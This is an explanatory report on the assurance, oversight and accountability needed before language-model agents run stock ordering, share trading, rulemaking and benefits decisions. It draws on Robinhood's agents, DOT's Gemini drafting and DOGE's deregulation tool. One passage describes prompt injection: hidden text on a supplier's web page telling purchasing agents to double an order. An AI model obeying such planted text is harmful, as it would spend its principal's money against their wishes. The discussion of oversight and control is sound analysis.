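# Assurance and oversight required before language models run logistics, markets or public decision functions

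## What it means for a language model to run a function, and where it already happens

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Two of the best-known suppliers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. For their first few years in public use, these programs mostly answered questions. Companies and governments have since begun connecting them to ordering systems, brokerage accounts and official files, in some cases without a person checking each step. Regulators, engineers, lawyers and the firms that sell or use the systems disagree about what evidence and safeguards should be required beforehand.

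A *language model agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that it can place orders, move money or change records as well as write text. A tool is an operation the model may request, such as looking up a price or submitting an order. Conventional software gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, and the model produces either an answer or a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Every action passes through this software, which can refuse it. A *hard limit* is a cap that software or institutions outside the model enforce.

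*Delegation* means giving an agent authority to carry out a function, which can range from drafting for approval to acting alone. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument, gathered before and during use, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated setting. *Oversight* is how people or other systems monitor, correct and stop an agent. *Accountability* means that a named person or body must explain a decision, can face sanctions for it and must repair any harm it causes.

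Suppose a local council uses an agent to decide housing support claims. Test results from a thousand old claims would be assurance. A supervisor who reads a sample of decisions each day and can switch the agent off would provide oversight. Accountability would be the council's duty to explain a refusal to the tenant, and to pay the arrears if the refusal was wrong. A council could easily have assurance without oversight or accountability. The agent could have excellent test results while nobody is on duty to stop it, and the council and its software supplier could pass a tenant back and forth.

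### Four degrees of authority

How much an agent does before a person looks at the result varies a great deal, and most arrangements fit one of four degrees.

| Degree | Stock order: a grocer is running low on tinned tomatoes | Trade: an investor holds too many shares in one company | Benefits decision: a tenant claims housing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The agent reports that the shop will run out by Thursday. The manager works out an order. | The agent points out the concentration. The investor decides whether to sell. | The agent summarises the file and lists the relevant rules. An official decides. |
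| Drafts | The agent fills in an order for 40 cases. The manager corrects it and sends it. | The agent writes out a sell order. The investor enters it herself. | The agent writes a decision letter. The official revises and issues it. |
| Acts after approval | The agent submits the order once the manager presses "approve". | The agent holds the trade until the investor confirms it on her phone. | The agent changes the record and sends the letter once the official signs off. |
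| Acts alone | The agent orders 40 cases overnight. The manager sees them in a log, or on the loading dock. | The agent sells, and the investor gets a notification. | The agent refuses the claim. The tenant receives a letter that no official has read. |

A model that drafts orders for a manager to send can look almost identical on a screen to one that sends them after she approves. But a manager who has to send each order herself must at least handle it, whereas a manager with an "approve" button can release forty orders in a minute. The arrangement with the button is usually called a *human in the loop*. It requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect, but doesn't ensure that the person reads the order first.

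The degree depends on the arrangement, so the same model can advise one customer and trade alone for another. A single agent can also hold several degrees at once. For example, it might reorder tomatoes alone up to £500, ask for approval above that, and only advise on new suppliers. The degree also doesn't measure the stakes. If an agent orders forty cases of tomatoes too many, they can be stored until somebody buys them, but a tenant whose claim is wrongly refused may lose her home before an appeal succeeds. An agent that grants small refunds alone may therefore be less worrying than one that refuses claims, even if an official signs each refusal.

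The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) draws a related distinction in *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 post by its working group on agents in government. The post contrasts earlier tools that respond when prompted with systems that plan their own steps while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. Its definition of "agentic AI" refers to several co-ordinated agents pursuing complex objectives over extended periods. A single model with access to one brokerage account might not meet that definition, even though it could also lose its owner's money.

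### How language models differ from older automation

Computers were trading shares and calculating benefits long before language models existed, often without a person approving each case. Rule-based programs follow conditions that a programmer wrote. A trading program might buy shares when the price falls 3% below its recent average and stop at 10,000 shares, while eligibility software compares a claimant's income with a threshold. Mistakes in these rules can do great damage. A reversed sign can make a trading program sell when it should buy, and a faulty income formula can underpay every claimant it is applied to. But someone can read the rules and test them on last year's data before the program is used, and can find the faulty line afterwards.

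A language model accepts open-ended instructions instead. Someone can ask it to "keep the shelves full without tying up too much cash" and let it decide what "too much" means. It can also take into account a letter from a claimant explaining that their hours change with the seasons, when a form with one box for monthly income has no room for that explanation. But nobody has written down what the model will do in each case, so a tester can only try examples and hope they resemble the cases it will later handle.

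Repeating the same example may not give the same answer either. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a particular claim has a 0.9 probability of being judged "eligible" and a 0.1 probability of being judged "not eligible". Out of 10,000 identical claims, about 1,000 tenants would receive refusals. A tester who ran the claim once would most likely see an approval, and even ten independent runs would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of showing no refusal. Operators can reduce this variation by turning off the random draw, but small differences in how the supplier's machines process the calculation can still change an answer. Two claimants who describe the same facts in different words may also still get different answers.

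A threshold check reads numbers from fixed fields, whereas an agent reads news stories, supplier emails and claimants' letters, which reach the model as text alongside its instructions. Anyone who can write to the agent can therefore try to instruct it. A supplier's web page might contain a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling purchasing agents to double the order, and the model may comply. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The line would have no effect on a program that reads only the price field.

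Finally, the system can change without the user doing anything. Many organisations use a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can adjust or retire it. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, but only for a limited time. Test results from March may therefore not apply to the model in use in September, and a user who wants assurance then has to repeat at least some of the tests.

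Hard limits work as well on language model agents as on older systems. A £500 cap on orders binds an agent exactly as it binds a rule-based program, because the cap does not depend on what the model produces. However, the cap does not prevent bad orders within that limit.

### Robinhood's trading agents

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, an American brokerage app with more than 28 million funded customers, began letting customers connect an agent of their choice to its trading system. This is an unusually well-documented case of delegation to agents that can act alone. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside services.

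Robinhood (2026) said at launch that the agent would have a dedicated account, separate from the rest of the customer's portfolio, and could use only the funds the customer had deposited there. The customer receives a notification of each trade, can follow a live feed of activity, and can disconnect the agent with a button. The first version handled only shares, but within about two months, by the end of July, the company had added options and crypto.

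Customers can review what the agent is about to do or configure it to trade without prior approval, according to lawyers at Husch Blackwell writing on the legal site LexBlog. The launch disclosures warn that an agent may place orders "without your direct input on each transaction".

The separate account is probably the strongest safeguard in the design, because it prevents the agent from trading with the customer's other savings. It protects privacy much less, since a connected agent can see all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances and order history, according to LexBlog. The disconnect button is also a weaker safeguard, because it works only if the customer notices trouble in time, and Robinhood warns in its disclosures that agents' trading strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Robinhood also states that it does not supervise, monitor or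 audit the agents that customers connect, which leaves assurance to customers, who will seldom have the means to do it.

On 29 September the company announced agents inside the app itself. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the user picked one of two OpenAI models or an Anthropic model and then typed instructions in plain English. These ranged from a $200 purchase of Ford shares to "Loops", standing tasks that can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run all night looking for opportunities. The safeguards are similar to those of May: a dedicated account, user-set limits on how much the agent can trade at a time, and an optional confirmation step. Customers can now delegate trading by writing an instruction, without knowing how to set up and connect an agent as they had to in May.

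Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice and likens it to a customer asking the internet or a friend. But the agent also places the order, which a friend would not normally do. Roberts and the Husch Blackwell lawyers both consider it unsettled who is legally responsible.

The brokerages eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let users connect their own agents, Roberts writes, though none had yet offered a version for non-technical users on Robinhood's scale.

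Published counts of Robinhood's agent accounts differ mostly because they were taken on different dates. The technology news site The Information reported more than 70,000 accounts as of early July. In its second-quarter results of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) counted nearly 100,000 customers who had opened such accounts, with over $100 million in them. Two months later, in its announcement of the in-app agents, Robinhood (2026) put the number at over 150,000 since launch. Vlad Tenev, the chief executive, told investors in late October that the accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). All of these figures, including the one in The Information, come from Robinhood, which has an interest in making adoption look fast because it earned most of its first-quarter revenue from customers' trading.

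Even taken at face value, the numbers are small next to the rest of Robinhood's business. About one customer in 190 had opened an agent account by late September. The $250 million is roughly 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers hold on the platform. In July the average agent account contained a little over $1,000, against about $13,000 per funded customer overall. Consistent with this, Robinhood vice president Abhishek Fatehpuria told The Information that customers were largely experimenting, and that some used the accounts mainly for research or to set agents against one another. In Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), he also mentioned people rebalancing their portfolios. The counts cover accounts opened, not accounts in use, and they do not separate customers who approve each trade from those who let the agent act alone. The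 number who let the agent act alone would be the most useful for judging how far delegation has gone.

Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day by late September. *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (finanzen.at, 2026), which covers the same company event, reports that agents were using Robinhood's *tools* that often. The second version is far more plausible, because 30 million operations a day across 150,000 accounts is 200 per account. That would be a very high rate of trading for accounts of this size but an ordinary rate of looking up prices and balances.

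### Logistics and government

Delegation is harder to measure outside finance. A listed brokerage has an incentive to tell investors how many customers have tried a new product, but a retailer that lets an agent reorder stock has no similar incentive to publish how many purchase orders went out without anyone reading them. A supplier's announcement that its software "uses agents" doesn't specify whether they advise or act alone. Some of the more detailed public evidence on models managing stock comes from experiments in which researchers gave them simulated supply chains or small shops to run. These experiments can show what agents do with authority, but not how many businesses have granted it.

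The OECD working group reports that nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI. This is weak evidence of delegation, because it covers AI in general and would be true of a country whose only system was a chatbot answering questions about passports. The group's members, who come from governments already dealing with agents, write that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep such systems safe and trustworthy. They describe a shift towards systems that act, but they do not count the decisions on benefits or licences that agents make. The US Transportation Department's use of a language model to draft rules is among the more prominent public examples, and it is at the second degree because officials still have to issue the rules.

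By late 2026, agents with real authority exist, at least one large company offers them to the general public, and the sums they are known to control are modest. Very few people object to an agent that points out an empty shelf. The dispute is over what somebody must show, and to whom, before an agent is given a particular degree of authority. Robinhood's terms of May 2026 are permissive, since the customer may let the agent trade alone once the company has shown them a risk disclosure. This approach relies on the person who chooses the setting also owning the money. A tenant whose claim an agent refuses did not choose the setting, and neither did an investor on the other side of the market when thousands of agents sell at once.

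## The view that models should be used now under existing rules

The most permissive position is that companies and agencies should use language models now, wherever the models do a job about as well as current staff, and that existing law is enough to govern the results. Trump administration officials have pushed this position furthest in American public administration. They planned first to use a model to help rescind half of all federal regulations, and later to draft transport safety rules with one, though the general argument doesn't depend on either project.

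### The comparison with human work

Adopters compare a model with the people it would help or replace, because those people usually make mistakes too. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in July 2026 that agencies' contractors used to photocopy public comments on proposed rules, clip them out and sort the clippings into categories. Software now does this quickly and "rather effectively", he said, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Adopters can answer the objection that a model will misfile some comments by asking how many the contractors misfiled. They can make the same comparison in stock control, where models have had lower costs than human players in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain.

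Delay also harms people, though they are harder to see than those harmed by a wrong decision. Suppose a council's officials decide 10,000 housing claims a year, wrongly refuse 3% of them and take eight weeks over each. A model wrongly refuses 4% and takes one week. Switching to the model would add 100 wrongful refusals a year and spare tenants 70,000 weeks of waiting, or 700 weeks for each extra wrongful refusal. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it. But a council that turned the model down only because it makes mistakes would be giving the waiting no weight. It would also have no good reason to refuse a model that was both faster and more accurate than its officials. The calculation needs both error rates, so a council that has never counted its officials' mistakes cannot do it.

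Adopters also expect to learn more from use than from tests, since testers can only try the cases they think of. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the department is starting before everything is ready. According to the plan, the department has a strong foundation in strategy and governance but lacks some of the core technical capabilities it needs to work at scale, and it will revise the plan every two years as its experience grows. Learning by doing works best when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. A grocer finds out within days that an agent ordered too many tomatoes, but if a model leaves a clause out of a pipeline safety rule, the department may not find out until a pipeline fails.

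### Existing law and technology-neutral rules

Adopters see little need for a new approval process because the law already binds whoever uses a model. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take public comments, and courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, accepts part of this argument. In *Don’t Believe the Hype*, which sets out the group's position, Skerry (2026) writes that agencies must still comply with the Act and cannot point to AI as a reason for having satisfied it.

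The broader principle is *technology-neutral regulation*, in which a rule states a duty or a result and leaves the choice of tool to the firm or agency. A bank must not discriminate unlawfully when it lends, whether it uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model to decide. Supporters argue that a rule about a particular technology needs a definition that soon goes out of date. A rule written for chatbots that answer questions might not cover an agent that trades. Firms could also avoid such a rule by doing the same job with a program just outside the definition. Supporters also argue that extra requirements for models would help keep existing procedures in place, including human ones with worse results.

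A technology-neutral duty can still require more of a language model than of older software. If a firm must have adequate controls, a few checks may be enough for a fixed formula, but a model that can give different answers to the same question needs repeated testing.

British financial authorities long relied on this approach, although the Bank of England changed its view in 2026. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a separate regime makes named senior managers answerable for their parts of the business. Both apply whether a person or a program dealt with the customer, so a lender whose model gave misleading answers about a loan could not defend itself by saying that no employee wrote them.

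The approach works less well where existing rules were written on the assumption that a person does the work. For instance, if Robinhood is right that hosting a trading agent is not financial advice, the duties attached to advice do not apply, even though the agent may be choosing the shares. Existing laws can also conflict. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a potential clash between American rulemaking law, which emphasises transparency, and procurement law, which emphasises quick commercial purchases, often without a thorough transparency audit. An agency could therefore buy a drafting tool properly and later be unable to explain to a court how it reached its conclusions.

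### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its employees, including division heads, senior attorneys and rule-writers, how Google's language model Gemini could draft regulations. Jesse Coburn reported on the demonstration for ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, on 26 January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. According to one attendee, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. Two remembered him saying that it could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds.

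The presenter then asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule and asks for comments. Such a notice normally has a preamble explaining the agency's reasons and the proposed text of the rule. One staff member recalled that the sample lacked the rule text, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations and bind airlines or railways.

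This is one person's memory of a live demonstration, and a careful drafter would give the model far more than a few keywords. But it suggests a problem with the 80% to 90% figure. The presenter reportedly dismissed much of what goes into DOT preambles as "word salad". A preamble can make up most of a notice, so a model could write nearly all of the document and still leave out the part that people have to obey.

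At a leadership meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said he wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. He said getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, saying "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

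A reasonable argument for "good enough" rules is that complex rules can take years, and an adequate safety rule now may prevent more deaths than an excellent one in 2030. However, Zerzan's reported remarks don't include a test for whether a rule is adequate. The time saved also depends heavily on how long staff spend checking the drafts, which Zerzan's figure of 20 minutes leaves out. If Gemini did 80% to 90% of the drafting, staff would finish five to ten times faster with no checking, but only two to two and a half times faster if checking took 30% of the time that drafting used to take.

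The department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January, according to a staff member briefed on it. None of the main White House documents promoting AI in government had explicitly called for using it to write regulations. Zerzan described DOT as the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, one calling it "a marketing thing".

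As of early October 2026, DOT does not appear to have acknowledged any published rule as drafted with Gemini, replied publicly to ProPublica's account or faced a court challenge over the plan. In May Skerry said it was still unknown whether such a rule would survive in court. She cites the advocacy group Governing for Impact, which argues that the Administrative Procedure Act can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement, which would rule out handing the work over entirely. The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that the drafts are sound. A published rule does not ordinarily show which passages a model wrote, so an airline or a passenger group might not know there was anything to challenge. The aviation rule could even have been published since January without anyone outside the department recognising it.

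### DOGE's proposal to rescind half of federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk, had proposed a larger project in a slide presentation dated 1 July 2025, which The Washington Post described in *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. A model would analyse about 200,000 regulations to find those that the law no longer required, and DOGE expected to eliminate about 100,000 of them by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. According to the slides, the tool had already helped to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

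James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief attorney, defended the idea as a logical way for an administration with limited time to advance its regulatory agenda. A HUD employee who took part was less impressed. The employee told The Washington Post that the tool flagged several places where a regulation went beyond the statute, but that in a couple of them it had misread the language and the regulation was correct. Staff caught these errors, which supports the adopters' claim that people learn from use, but this doesn't show how many errors they missed.

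DOGE's comparison of its tool with human work was poor. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, published in May 2026, reports that DOGE's slides estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 comments would take people roughly 36 hours and the tool 2.4 hours. The human estimate allows about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official called it "wildly incorrect" because review often took weeks, even for rules the department was hurrying. If human review takes longer than DOGE assumed, the tool could save more time than DOGE claimed, but the mistake suggests that nobody had measured the work before DOGE promised to automate it.

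The January deadline passed with nowhere near 100,000 rules eliminated, and DOGE has since closed as an office. The White House claimed 646 deregulatory actions under its wider campaign, but according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion*, 428 of these were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials, leaving 218 others. One action can remove many sections, so this number cannot be compared directly with DOGE's target. Still, Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found in March that the administration had eliminated only a handful of big-ticket rules. The clearer change was a drop in new rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Mid-year 2026* (2026), which welcomes the trend, counted 1,454 final rules by 30 June and expected fewer than 3,000 for the year.

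It is hard to say how much the tool contributed. If drafting had been the main obstacle to repealing rules, automating it should have produced many more repeals. The main obstacle may instead be legal procedure or political opposition, or agencies may hardly have used the tool. A source familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that neither those documents nor the Federal Register showed whether the department had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool. Elliott (2026) reports in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* that the department has also withheld records about DOGE's use of AI, in part by citing a legal privilege that does not exist. This lack of disclosure is a problem for the argument that existing law is enough, because courts and the public can enforce a duty only if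 they can find out what the agency did.

### People who never chose the tool

The main objection to the whole position is that a wrong safety rule or benefits decision harms people who, unlike Robinhood's customers, never chose the tool. A passenger, for example, cannot opt out of an aviation rule. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the department's plan to having a high-school intern write its rules, and warned that "people are going to get hurt". Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, said at the July panel that a company that automates badly will probably lose sales, whereas a public agency faces no such check and its service gets worse.

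Smaller decisions can go wrong in the same way. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether National Endowment for the Humanities grants fell under diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. One museum lost a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and air-conditioning system after ChatGPT flagged the grant as DEI, according to court documents reported in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026).

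Adopters reply that the model only drafts or recommends and that staff still do the final review. DOT's presenter was not much concerned about invented facts in Gemini's drafts because staff would be responsible for catching them. DOGE promised in its slides that agency teams would "make all the decisions".

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, probably gives the best argument for this view, although he is sceptical of both projects. He writes that senior officials have always delegated work to fallible juniors and managed the risk with clear instructions and attentive review. A model can be useful on the same terms. But he would not use one where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but it is much harder to check a model's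 claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant case.

Final review is also a weaker safeguard if the procedure favours one answer. In DOGE's instructions to reviewers, included in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), eliminating the flagged provisions is "the default case". A reviewer who accepts a deletion selects "agree". One who wants to keep a section that the tool flags as unnecessary should write three or four sentences explaining why, while one who wants to delete a section that the tool would keep needs only about one. The criteria also go beyond what the law requires and include whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its benefits, which is partly a political judgement. Staff still make the final decision, but a tired reviewer with hundreds of rows left will find it much easier to delete than to keep.

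Reviewers need time to look for a model's mistakes, however often they catch them. DOT lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the first year of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys. Ascher proposes limiting the text an agency generates to what its staff can review. Under that rule, a department with fewer lawyers would have to draft less with Gemini, but Zerzan wanted it to draft more.

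## The view that people must keep making the decisions

Some critics would accept a model's draft if staff had enough time to check it. Others hold that a person must make public decisions, not just check them. They have two arguments for this, which people often treat as one. The legitimacy argument is that, in each decision, a public body may use its power over someone only if a person with authority weighs the evidence, gives reasons and answers challenges. The argument about lasting control concerns what happens to a society over decades as its institutions need fewer people to run them. Someone can accept either argument without the other. A council might explain every refusal properly and still employ too few people to take the work back. Someone can also want a tenant to get an explanation without thinking that humanity is losing control of its governments.

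### The duty to give reasons

American rulemaking law puts the legitimacy argument into practice. After the public comments on a proposed rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to consider the comments and publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts expect this statement to answer the significant objections. An engineer who warns that a certain valve tends to fail after 14 months cannot veto a pipeline rule, but the agency has to respond to her warning.

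Courts also require *reasoned decision-making*, which means that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. This applies to repealing a rule as well as writing one. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Transportation Department's road-safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it no longer expected the automatic belts to do much good. The Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

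The agency must also have acted on the reasons it gives. A court ordinarily judges a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and government lawyers cannot defend it later with better ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, seemed "contrived". That reason might have been good enough if the department had acted on it.

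A language model can write a respectable rationale for almost any decision in minutes. Ascher warns in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the plausibility of a model's text is only loosely related to its accuracy, and that models will probably produce "weak but colorable arguments" if a user steers them that way. If an official decides to repeal a rule and then asks Gemini for a preamble, the preamble might discuss three alternatives that nobody at the agency considered, and it would look like the work that *State Farm* requires. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling, who says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He wants reviewers to see the prompts as well as the output, which would help because a prompt such as "justify repealing this rule" shows that the decision came before the reasons.

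Senior officials seldom write their own reasons, however, and the law has long allowed this. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but it let subordinates sift and analyse the evidence first. Later in the same dispute, it said that courts should not probe an official's mental processes. An adopter can fairly ask why a model should not do the work that subordinates do.

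The best argument for this view is probably that people can question a human subordinate. If a congressional committee asks a staff lawyer why she chose an inspection every 18 months, she may be evasive or misremember, but she took part in the choice and can lose her job over it. A model asked the same question generates another plausible text, which may not describe how it produced its first answer. American courts have not settled how much of the weighing behind a decision a model may do.

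The closest ruling so far came in May 2026, when the federal judge Colleen McMahon decided a challenge to DOGE's termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT about grants. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) explains that Congress gave authority over these grants to the endowment's chair, who must normally receive a council's recommendation before deciding on an application. McMahon found that DOGE officials had exercised "decisive authority" over the terminations without any statutory right to do so. The officials also overrode recommendations from the endowment's own leadership, according to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE officials, testified that he had not defined "DEI" for ChatGPT and did not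 know how it interpreted the term.

The grounds that McMahon lists at the start of her opinion are free speech, equal protection and lack of statutory authority, although Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, which quotes that testimony, describes the ruling as a finding that the process was "arbitrary and capricious". The case therefore shows that using a model does not excuse officials who break the law, and that it matters who decided, but not that a model's reasons can never satisfy the duty. If the chair himself had run the same prompts, he might have had the authority to act, but the constitutional problems would have remained.

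### Hearings and hidden rules

American law gives the public a chance to comment on a general rule, and gives an individual notice and a hearing when an agency applies the rule to her. *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by the law professor Danielle Citron, argues that ordinary software was weakening these safeguards, because automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time without following either procedure. Programmers who turn a benefits policy into code often change its substance, as they did in Colorado. The altered policy then governs every case, although nobody published it or invited comments.

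Hearings do not reliably correct errors made by automated systems. A claimant whose notice gives no proper reasons does not know what to dispute. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Hearing officers also tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert could explain the fault, but courts usually decide how much procedure a person is owed by applying the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which involves weighing the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose the expert would cost $60,000 and the claim is worth $3,000. The test would count against paying for the expert at this hearing and at every similar one, even if the same fault had affected 500 people whose claims were together worth $1.5 million.

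Many people also never appeal. If a model wrongly refuses 4% of a council's 10,000 housing claims, and a quarter of the 400 tenants affected appeal and win, 300 will still go without support. A right to a human hearing afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for a careful decision at the start.

Citron feared that agencies would choose crude policies because these are easier to code. She cites a report that technical staff in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Language models ease this worry because they can follow such policies without a formula. But they aggravate another of her worries, because it is harder to prove that a model has been applying a rule that isn't in the policy when there is no faulty line of code for an expert to find.

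### What the law requires of public bodies now

European law comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a benefit refusal does. The article has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need such a decision, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public bodies, because a parliament can pass the necessary law. Germany, for example, allows fully automated administrative decisions where a law permits them and an official would have no discretion.

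European data protection authorities read Article 22 as requiring that a human reviewer have the authority and competence to change the result, so a council could not avoid the article by having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A model's recommendation could therefore count as a decision even when a person makes the formal one. By contrast, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with looser rules that allow most solely automated decisions, provided that people can learn of them, contest them and obtain human intervention. The limits are tighter where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records.

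Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to *automation bias* (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), override its output and stop it. Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits are on the high-risk list, but systems that draft regulations are not on it as such. Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It would allow an agent to refuse claims on its own under a supervisor who can intervene, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid this.

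Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet bind anyone. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses on the high-risk list, including benefits, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until then, a local council in the EU that automates benefit refusals has to comply with the GDPR but not with the AI Act's oversight rules.

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people human review and a way to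 appeal where appropriate. Since the April 2026 deadline, an agency has had to stop any use that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. A claimant ordinarily cannot sue over a breach of such a memorandum.

M-25-21 also doesn't bind state governments, which run much of American welfare. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) reports that AI systems make decisions affecting tens of millions of low-income people, in areas such as food assistance, Medicaid enrolment and disability payments. That total includes older automated systems, so it doesn't show how many of these people were assessed by a language model.

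### One proposed rule and one refusal

The legal tests depend on how far an official relies on the model, which cannot be determined from the software's label. Suppose the Transportation Department wants operators to inspect a type of pipeline valve more often than every two years. An engineer studies the failure records and decides on an inspection every 12 months. The model only drafts a preamble from her memo, and she corrects the draft.

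Suppose that nobody has chosen an interval, and the model proposes 18 months with three paragraphs of reasons. The engineer has made the decision if she checks the proposal against the failure records and could defend choosing it over 12 months. If she just finds the reasons convincing and passes them to her manager, the model has in effect decided, even though the document would carry the same signature either way.

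A model can also determine the outcome without recommending anything. If it summarises 6,000 comments on the proposal but leaves out the warning about failures after 14 months, the officials may debate the interval carefully without ever learning of the strongest objection to 18 months. Ascher suggests running the model on comments from past rulemakings that the agency has already analysed itself, and comparing new summaries with a sample of comments that staff consider significant. If neither check is practical, he thinks agencies may have to do without the model.

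The housing claim has the same weakness. A tenant who earns well in summer and little in winter explains this in a letter. The model's summary gives her summer income and omits the letter. An official applies the rule correctly to the summary and refuses the claim. The official has made the decision without weighing the tenant's evidence. A sensible minimum would be for officials to read the claimant's own documents before any refusal and to write the main reason themselves. Experiments are needed to find out whether officials check summaries against the original documents in practice.

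The refusal arguably needs closer human attention than the draft rule, even though the rule affects more people. Pipeline companies and safety groups have weeks to read and challenge a proposed rule. The tenant is the only outsider who sees her refusal, and she may not find out if the summary left something out.

### Losing influence while every system works

These safeguards would not fully answer the argument about lasting control, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out most fully. In this account, people could lose control even if no system seizes power and each one appears to do its job well, whereas many warnings about AI involve a system that turns against its users.

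The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has an incentive to educate them, keep them reasonably healthy and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underrate this second reason because no society has ever been without it.

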